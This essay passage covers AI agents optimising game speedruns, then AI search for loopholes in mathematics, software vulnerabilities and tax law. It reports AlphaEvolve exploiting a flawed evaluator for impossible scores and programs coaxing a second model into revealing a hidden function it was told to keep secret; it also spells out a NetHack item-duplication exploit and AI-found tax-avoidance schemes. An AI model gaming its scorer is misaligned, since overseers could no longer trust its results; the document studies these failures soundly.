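In *SuperTux*, as in Mario games, the player runs and jumps to the end of a level, here as a penguin. Fujinuma and colleagues tested eleven agents on it, the nine from *Pokémon Blue* and two more. They gave the agents a 9,498-frame seed from a live run by GPT-5.6 Sol, and also had them make a run from scratch.

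| Agent | Best run from the seed | Best run from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9,428 | 1,844 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8,412 | 1,845 |
| GLM 5.2 | 8,887 | 2,405 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Inkling and Inkling-Small | 8,412 or slower | Never finished |

The five agents not in the table finished both from scratch and from the seed, and their times from scratch were between those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2. So the slowest run from scratch took less than a third as long as the fastest seeded run. GLM 5.3 improved the seed by 11 percent, more than any other agent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro shortened it by only 70 frames. The three weakest agents had a run only when given the seed.

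Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that an agent given a working run improves it locally and keeps its route. This is striking because a seeded agent has everything an unseeded one has, plus the seed. Nothing in their description stops it from discarding the seed and writing a new run, which eight of the eleven could evidently do, but they either didn't try or didn't succeed.

The format probably encourages this. An edit to an early frame usually ruins everything after it, as TASers know, so an agent that removes a pause at frame 1,000 may have to rewrite the remaining 8,498 frames. Small changes near the end are much safer but can gain little. An agent that always builds on its best working list will tend to pick the safe changes, and those never add up to a new run. Marzojr raised nearly the same objection on the TASVideos forum, arguing that a search that discards whatever looks worse for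 the moment will miss any plan that has to get worse first.

I would be wary, though, of reading much about routes into this result.

A *SuperTux* level runs more or less in one direction, so a run five times as long as necessary is probably slow because the player hesitated or failed, not because the path was roundabout. In a separate test with a human player's seed, the biggest gain came from cutting ten failed lives. The agents may therefore have inherited mostly someone else's mistakes. That makes their local improvement look worse, but it is less informative about whether they could find a new route in the speedrunner's sense.

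### How many attempts

An agent that submits one list per turn gets 200 attempts. Bobo the King's script used 780 attempts for a single wall jump. *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668* (HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues, 2026) reports 70,432 rerecords, or returns to a savestate, for a run nine frames faster than its predecessor.

Fujinuma and colleagues also tried a larger budget, which they describe as 200 runs per turn in one place and unlimited in another. Even at 200 runs per turn, 200 turns would allow 40,000 attempts, much closer to what TASers use. With this budget, GLM 5.2 started from a human player's seed on the first level of *Super Mario Land* and got close to the human record of 37.6 seconds. With the ordinary budget, the one run made from scratch on that level stopped improving at 3,599 frames, or about a minute.

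The comparison is rough because the agents and conditions differed, but it suggests that a seed holds an agent back mainly when attempts are scarce. Fujinuma and colleagues found that the budget changed the results more than the choice of model did. This makes sense if the agent, like Bobo the King, decides what to vary and leaves a program to try the options. With one attempt per turn, the agent has to guess the right frame, but with 200 it can try every frame in a three-second window.

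### An old run, three frames faster

The seed runs described so far were deliberately slow. Fujinuma and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a seed they call near-optimal, an 18,834-frame tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.* published in 2003 by Bisqwit, who also wrote the *Rockman* bot. After 200 turns, the model had shortened the run by three frames.

"Near-optimal" is an overstatement. TASVideos timed the run at 5:15.65 and has since replaced it. By 2023 live players had reached 4:54, about 20 seconds faster, although the two timings start at different moments. The agent therefore saved three frames out of roughly a thousand available. Most of the time people had saved since 2003 came from better techniques, which a few hundred small edits to an old input list are unlikely to discover.

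Merging two fast runs worked better and saved 26 frames over the faster of the two. The arithmetic favors merging. If the runs take $A_i$ and $B_i$ frames for the $i$-th part of the game, then taking the better version of each part gives

$$\sum_i \min(A_i, B_i) \le \min\Bigl(\sum_i A_i,\ \sum_i B_i\Bigr).$$

The inputs for one part work only if the game is in the right state when that part begins, so somebody has to fix the inputs where the parts meet. This work is tedious but needs no new ideas, so it may be a good job for an agent.

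### What the models already know

A language model may have read guides to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Pokémon*, which makes it hard to tell whether it discovered a faster way or remembered one. Fujinuma and colleagues therefore compared *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a similar game that far fewer people have written about. The best improvement over the seed was 24.4 percent on *Pokémon* and 5.9 percent on *Tuxemon*, where four of the eleven agents never got an edited run to the first gym. Kimi K3 was well ahead on *Pokémon* but made no progress on *Tuxemon*, while Inkling-Small rose from last place to third.

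Fujinuma and colleagues infer that the models had seen the popular games in training. That is likely, but the seeds also differed. The *Pokémon* seed was an agent's live run with two blackouts in it, and removing one of them accounted for most of Kimi K3's gain. The *Tuxemon* seed was a scripted route of 105,400 frames, which probably offered no such easy improvement. Some of the gap between 24.4 and 5.9 percent must come from this difference in seeds.

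A TASer doesn't care whether a trick is remembered or new, as long as it saves frames, but the difference matters a great deal in judging who has the ideas. None of the gains that Fujinuma and colleagues explain came from a new glitch.

### Newer models finish games

SpeedrunBench tested models from the summer of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The newer models' results seem to be about finishing a game, not finishing it fast. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* puts the cost of that run at $571. Hawking (2026), in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, reports that four agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon beat *Minecraft* together in just over a day, for about $520. Speedrunners finish either game in minutes.

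The way these agents worked is more relevant to speedrunning than their times. The *Minecraft* agents wrote 2,783 programs. GPT-6 Astra also won *NetHack*, a notoriously unforgiving text-based dungeon game, on its third attempt. Kenny had assumed in January that a model would need a meticulously handmade harness, the software that connects it to the game, but the agent built its own, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). The agent could also consult the game's source code.

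Agents' ability to write search tools may be the bigger change for TASing. NobodyNada had to write a program to search the Mother Brain fight, and bad_boot rebuilt *Super Mario 64* to get a fast simulator. Most players with a good hunch can't do either. If an agent can write such a tool in a day, more hunches will be tested properly, even if people still come up with them.

### Finding glitches in the code

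Reading code is another way to look for glitches, and people did it first. On the TASVideos forum, Personman quotes an article whose writer took a quick look at the decompiled code of *Super Mario 64*, which people had turned back into readable form. The writer found that the game writes to a wrong address if the number for the sound setting is too large, and that pressing the sound option on the file menu triggers this bug. It can disable some code on the title screen. The writer gave up on exploiting it and left it for anyone interested.

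Few old games have readable code, but language models are making it easier to produce. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, describes how Chris Lewis used Claude to decompile *Snowboard Kids 2*, a 1999 Nintendo 64 game. Success is easy to test because the new code must compile to exactly the same instructions as the original. Lewis was not looking for glitches, but the *Super Metroid* and *Super Mario Bros.* code execution runs both relied on readable listings of the games' code.

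The clearest case of a model finding an exploit this way comes from *NetHack*. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, Thacker (2026) describes using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue to look for a bug that would crash the game at a chosen moment. The model found one within a few hours. *NetHack* wraps terminal widths above 32,767 columns around to negative numbers, much like the water level in *Super Mario 64*, so a width of 65,529 becomes −7. The game then sets aside too little memory, writes past the end of it, and crashes.

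The crash was useful because of how *NetHack* saves:

1. The player drops an item and takes the stairs to another level.
2. The game saves the level he has left, with the item on its floor.
3. Before the game updates its record of what he is carrying, he resizes the terminal and crashes it.
4. The recovery program combines the new level file with the old record, so the item is now both on the floor and in his pack.

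Thacker copied wands that grant wishes, among other items, and used the copies to summon hordes of krakens, which are worth a lot of experience. He reached 29,926,212 points, the highest score for that version on the game's main public server. He was playing for score, but the same trick would help anyone who wanted to finish quickly.

A program that searches by playing would have had little chance of finding this bug. Almost no game-playing agents can resize the window, and Cook and colleagues knew of none that could open the settings menu. An agent that resized the window at random would also have needed a staircase and a dropped item at the same moment to get anything useful. A model that reads the code doesn't have to reach the right situation first, and it can recognize a crash as valuable before anyone has used it.

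Part of the idea came from people, however. Thacker knew that he wanted a crash and what for, because he had heard about such "hacked runs" from a player called Demo. A year earlier, Demo had asked whether the terminal's width and height could cause trouble in the code. The hunch was right, but Demo had not followed it up. The model, apparently without being told of it, found and confirmed the bug within hours.

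GamesBeat's *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities* reports that Fiedler had Claude review his own code in 2026 and now urges developers to fix their security bugs because AI can find them. No speedrun yet seems to depend on a glitch that a language model found by reading code. A player found the crash behind the *Super Mario Bros. 2* warp by accidentally falling into lava. Someone reading the routine that looks for a free enemy slot could in principle have spotted the fault decades earlier, and an agent could now read every such routine in a decompiled game.

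The public server's developers fixed the bug while Thacker was still playing, after other players complained about all the wishes. They left his score at the top of the leaderboard.

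## Searching for loopholes outside games with AI

Emulated games suit automated search unusually well because they can be reset easily and replayed exactly, and they usually have a measurable goal. People now use AI to search in mathematics, ordinary software and tax law, which have these features to very different degrees.

| | Cheap resets | Exact replay | Measurable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated games | Yes | Yes | Yes, though people sometimes pick a bad one |
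| Mathematical constructions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone can write a sound scoring program |
| Software flaws | Yes, on a test copy | Usually | A crash is easy to detect, but its importance is not |
| Tax law | No | No | The tax saved is a number, but a court may disallow it |

### A language model that writes the search

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects that maximize or minimize some quantity, such as the tightest packing of 11 cubes into a larger cube. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 problems, some solved and some open, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

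AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs that produce candidates. A person writes the evaluator, a program that scores each candidate, and usually adds some advice. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of them go into the next round. marzojr described nearly the same cycle for finishing a game level, but with random changes to a list of inputs, whereas a language model can make the sort of change a programmer would.

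Calling a language model is slow, so Georgiev and colleagues mostly had it write programs that search for an object rather than programs that describe one. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and could try millions of candidates. The language model's role is similar to that of a TASer who writes a brute-force script.

AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, equaled it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that his team got comparable ones in a day or two, often outside its own fields.

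Human hunches still made a large difference. One problem asks for the longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of every $d$-th term, for every $d$, stays between −2 and 2. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before it slowed down. Georgiev and colleagues then suggested a multiplicative sequence, in which, for example, the sign at position 6 is the product of the signs at positions 2 and 3. With that hint it reached 380 terms in the same time. (The true maximum is 1,160, so neither result is good.)

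Another problem is to place as many points as possible on a 64 by 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had placed 110 and guessed that 112 was possible, but months of attempts had failed. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the best arrangement was probably almost symmetrical, with its center slightly off the middle of the grid and most points near the edge. It found an arrangement of 112 points after a few days.

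In a problem about sets of points in a finite plane, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets clearly larger than the best known. After Georgiev and colleagues told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, it immediately did much better and eventually matched that size. This resembles Bobo the King's claim that merely suspecting a wall jump was possible would have been enough to find one in *Yoshi's Island*. Knowing the size may also have pointed the language model to a construction in its training data.

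### A score better than the best possible

The evaluator has the same role here as the objective in a TASer's search, and it can be wrong in the same way. The clearest example is a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some pairs. Let $\rho$ be the share of pairs joined by a line, and $t$ the share of triples that form a triangle. The problem is to find how small $t$ can be for a given $\rho$.

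The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, so Georgiev and colleagues were using the problem as a test. If the points form two equal groups, with lines only between the groups, then $\rho = 1/2$ and there are no triangles. Three equal groups give $\rho = 2/3$ and $t = 2/9$. Between these two cases, the smallest possible value is

$$C(\rho) = \frac{(1-r)(2+r)^2}{18}, \qquad r = \sqrt{4-6\rho}.$$

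AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs covering the whole range of $\rho$. The evaluator plotted each graph as a point $(\rho, t)$, connected neighboring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. A smaller area was supposed to mean that the points lay closer to Razborov's curve.

The straight lines were the mistake. They assume that if two points are possible, everything on the line between them is possible too. But between $1/2$ and $2/3$ the true curve bulges upward. Halfway along, at $\rho = 7/12$, the line between the two corner cases is at

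$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0 + \tfrac{2}{9}\right) \approx 0.111, \qquad \text{while} \qquad C\left(\tfrac{7}{12}\right) \approx 0.119.$$

The search placed its points so that the lines between them cut off as much of the curve's bulges as possible, which made the total area smaller than the area under the true curve. The evaluator therefore gave credit for graphs with fewer triangles than any graph can have.

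Georgiev and colleagues realized something was wrong because they knew the theorem ruled out such a score for any valid answer. On an open problem, the same score would have looked like a new record.

For the repair they used two facts about the true curve. It never falls as $\rho$ increases, and it never rises more steeply than a slope of 3:

$$C(\rho) \le C(\rho') \le C(\rho) + 3(\rho' - \rho) \quad \text{for } \rho \le \rho'.$$

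The new evaluator draws a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to its right, and counts only the area that lies under all of these lines. At $\rho = 7/12$, the two corner cases now give

$$\min\left(\tfrac{2}{9},\ 3 \times \tfrac{1}{12}\right) \approx 0.222,$$

which is nearly twice the true value. This is a crude estimate, but it can only be too high. The search can no longer gain from gaps between its points and has to fill them with real graphs. With this evaluator, it converged to the correct curve.

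Georgiev and colleagues had asked AlphaEvolve only for 100 lists of numbers, without telling it what the problem was, because they expected the real problem to be too easy. AlphaEvolve could therefore exploit the evaluator without understanding graphs, much as the boat agent in *CoastRunners* needed no concept of a race.

### Other leaks, and a mistake by the people

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried went wrong in a similar way. AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated certain areas under it numerically. The search always ended up with a very irregular function whose areas were so badly estimated that its score was impossibly high. Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width. A TASer similarly narrows the input windows to save time, but here the limits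 would also keep the scores accurate.

In another experiment, the programs had to guess a hidden function. They could look up its value at a point or put a simple question to a second language model, which had been given the function and told not to reveal it. Both counted against them, the question more heavily. The second model had to be very cheap to run because scoring one program took hundreds of calls to it. When asked in a certain way whether the function was periodic, it sometimes began its answer by writing out the function. The best programs simply got it to do this as quickly as possible. Georgiev and colleagues limited the answers to "yes" and "no", which stopped the leak, but the cheap model still often got the answers wrong.

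Some evaluators guarded against loopholes from the start. One problem is to find cylinders of the same width that all touch one another. Nearly parallel cylinders might meet so far away that rounding errors would determine whether they counted as touching, so the evaluator accepted only contacts inside a fixed cube.

A surprising score can also mean that the people were wrong. In a problem about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true. They had AlphaEvolve look for polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs, but it couldn't rule out some of them. The error was in their reasoning, which relied on a case in which all the roots are real and equally far from zero, but an odd number of such roots can't add up to zero. More pairs worked than they had believed, and they conjectured two new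 inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, has since proved.

Telling a faulty score from a real discovery is part of the sixth job in *Kwirk*, judging the result. In mathematics, proofs are an unusually good tool for this because they don't depend on the evaluator. For one construction, a second Google system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into a form the proof checker Lean could verify. When the proofs became too hard for AlphaProof, Georgiev and colleagues checked them by hand.

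### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software can also run on a test machine that is easy to reset, and fuzzers such as IJON have long used this. Language models can also find flaws by reading the code. These flaws still have to go to someone who can decide whether they matter and fix them.

Fiedler told GamesBeat he had been a hardcore AI skeptic until a friend's warning led him to run Claude Fable 5 over his own networking libraries in July 2026. Many games use these libraries, and he had thought the ten-year-old code was completely secure. He worked from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., then spent days using the model to help fix the flaws it had found. He could move fast because he had written the code and didn't need to convince anyone else that the flaws were real.

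In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in widely used software. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* gives an early tally of 23,019 issues, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Anthropic and six outside security firms had assessed 1,752 of those and found more than 90 percent to be real. At about the same time, The Next Web put the number of patched flaws at 97.

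Anthropic publishes a ledger of the findings, which Garrity (2026) went through about five months into the project in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| Status of finding | Number | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, no confirmed fix | 2,096 | 8.0% |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 | 0.9% |
| In the ledger but apparently not yet reported | 191 | 0.7% |
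| Not yet in the ledger | 23,417 | 89.5% |

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help deciding which flaws to fix first and so has a commercial reason to stress how hard that decision is. But Anthropic gives the same explanation for the small numbers, writing in the ledger that independent human review is the "rate limiting step".

The reviewers have to decide whether a finding is a mistake or an ordinary bug with no effect on security, whether attackers can reach the faulty code, and whether someone else has already reported the flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

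Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of the findings it checked were real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This comparison is weak because a maintainer can reject a bad report in an afternoon, but a fix may take months, so withdrawals will outnumber fixes early on even if most reports are good. Withdrawn and duplicate findings make up 9 percent of the whole ledger, which is about what one would expect if 91.4 percent of findings were real. That share could still rise, since most maintainers had not yet confirmed or rejected the reports they had received.

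The evidence on severity is stronger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Inflated ratings are a practical problem because maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first, which doesn't work if nearly everything is rated urgent.

For every flaw the ledger marks as fixed, about ten reported flaws have no confirmed fix. The ledger probably understates the number of fixes, though, because Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk. When it listed 202 fixes, the company's dashboard showed 421. Maintainers also need time to fix flaws, so finders normally keep a new one private for about 90 days. But even with the dashboard's 219 additional fixes, nearly 1,900 reports would remain open.

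Some companies repair their own products much faster. Anthropic reports that a recent release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These examples come from the company that sells the model, but they fit Fiedler's experience. A firm can assign paid staff who know the code, while an open-source project may have only one volunteer with a backlog of messages.

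In the meantime some of the work goes to waste. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

TASers exploit glitches and have no need to repair them. They benefit from the fact that nobody can change the old cartridge, and one glitch that works is more useful to them than a thousand that might. An attacker similarly needs only one usable flaw. Software maintainers, however, have to deal with every report, so a program that finds flaws with little effort adds to their work until someone also makes flaws easier to judge and fix.

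### The tax code as a program

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, security researcher Schneier (2021) argues that AI will find loopholes in social rules as well as in computers. He defines a hack as something that a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Speedrunners would call this a glitch. Schneier treats the tax code as a kind of program that takes a year's financial information and calculates the tax owed.

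The tax code, like a program, has bugs, and only some of them are useful. A typo in the 2017 US tax law treated military death benefits as earned income, and some bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier counts this as a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less tax. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" was a vulnerability that companies used to move profits through subsidiaries in Ireland and the Netherlands to places with little or no tax, exploiting how three countries' laws interacted.

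With regulations and rulings, US tax law runs to about 70,000 pages, more than any tax lawyer can keep in mind. Schneier wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center that there is no reason an AI could not be trained on all of it, along with the court decisions. His *Hacking the Tax Code* adds that such a system would need a complete and precise definition of its goal, which he considers impossible. He called the idea "still science fiction", but not stupid.

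*OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), by two computer scientists and a tax law researcher, proposes "Shelter Check", an AI tool that would let the tax authorities, Congress, courts and researchers find tax-avoidance strategies before accountants and lawyers do.

Two years later, the same team tested how much language models had improved. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) wrote out 36 known tax strategies step by step, with the relevant law, the taxpayer's starting position and the goal. Most came from the public list of schemes that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has identified as abusive. Each one took a tax expert at least nine hours to write out.

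In the hardest test, the models received only the law, the starting position and the goal, and had to devise the strategy. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses the timing of investors' contributions to a shared fund so that the taxpayer receives most of a loss but little of the matching gain. The team searched court decisions and IRS documents and did not find it. The model may still have seen something similar in private papers, but tax advisers guard those closely.

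The models were much worse at recognizing when a strategy fails. Blair-Stanek and colleagues replaced one step in each strategy to make it unworkable, then asked the models whether the result was still viable, meaning that a taxpayer could at least argue for it. The right answer was always no, but OpenAI's o3 answered yes for 12 of the 36 strategies, Gemini 2.5 for 14 and Claude 4 for 20. To make a strategy work, the models sometimes assumed facts they hadn't been given. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are out of date.

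### A system without savestates

The main objection to treating law like a game is that law has no emulator and no exact rule for what happens next. A taxpayer who tries a new strategy files a return, may wait years for an audit, and may then face a judge who reads the statute differently from everyone before. The taxpayer can't reload a savestate from before filing, and a second taxpayer who does exactly the same thing may get a different result.

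Blair-Stanek and colleagues call a tax strategy viable if it has enough legal basis that the taxpayer may escape penalties, and correct if it would survive in court. Many strategies that people use are viable but not correct, and the people using them hope that nobody will check.

This makes even the amount of tax saved a treacherous objective. Suppose a strategy saves an amount $S$, the chance of an audit is $q$, the chance that a court then rejects the strategy is $r$, and the penalty is $P$. The average gain is

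$$E = (1 - qr)\,S - qr\,P.$$

If a tax strategy saves $1,000,000, has a one in ten chance of being audited, and is rejected in court nine times out of ten after an audit, with a $200,000 penalty for each rejection, the average gain is still $892,000. A search that maximizes this average, $E$, would therefore have little reason to look for real loopholes, since weak arguments that auditors rarely examine would score almost as well. Lawmakers would consider this reward hacking, though the taxpayer might not.

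Schneier notes that rules which leave more room for interpretation have more loopholes. He is probably right, but the same room lets a judge close a loophole without any change to the text. A game console can't decide that a wall jump goes against the spirit of *Super Mario Bros.*

One response to the lack of an emulator is to build one. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translated some tax rules into a formal model and ran scenarios in it to look for schemes. As Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe the method, simulated agents explore everything the model permits, and an unusually profitable sequence of actions may indicate a loophole. As in an emulated game, resets are easy and replay is exact.

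The translation is expensive, however, and it can introduce errors. If the programmers leave out an exception in the real law, the agents will find a profitable scheme that exists only in the model. The straight lines in the graph problem had the same effect, but a theorem exposed that mistake. In tax law, a lawyer would have to examine each scheme.

The other response is to do without an emulator. A language model can read the public text of the tax code, just as GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue found the *NetHack* crash by reading the game's code. Thacker could then test that crash in the real game, but for tax strategies the nearest automatic substitute for such a test is another language model acting as judge. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tried this too. The three best models scored between 0.30 and 0.48 for agreement with the human expert, where 1 means identical rankings of the strategies and 0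 means unrelated ones. A search that relied on such a judge would soon fill up with strategies that the judge rated highly but that would fail in court.

This matters more to a taxpayer than to the government. A taxpayer needs to know what a court will decide, but an agency that learns of a doubtful strategy can rule against it before anyone tries it. In late 2017, for example, people planned to prepay their 2018 property taxes to get around a new limit on deductions, and the IRS ruled before the end of the year that this would not work for most of them. Other fixes take much longer. When Schneier wrote, almost four years after the 2017 law, Congress had still not corrected the typo about death benefits, although everyone agreed it was a mistake.

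An agency using such a tool would also need people to sort its output, as software maintainers do. If checking a new strategy took nine hours, the minimum for writing out a known one, checking 1,000 candidates would take 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one lawyer.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given all 36 of their strategies to researchers at the IRS. They have published only five, partly to keep the rest out of future models' training data and partly because the collection would be just as useful to someone trying to pay less tax.
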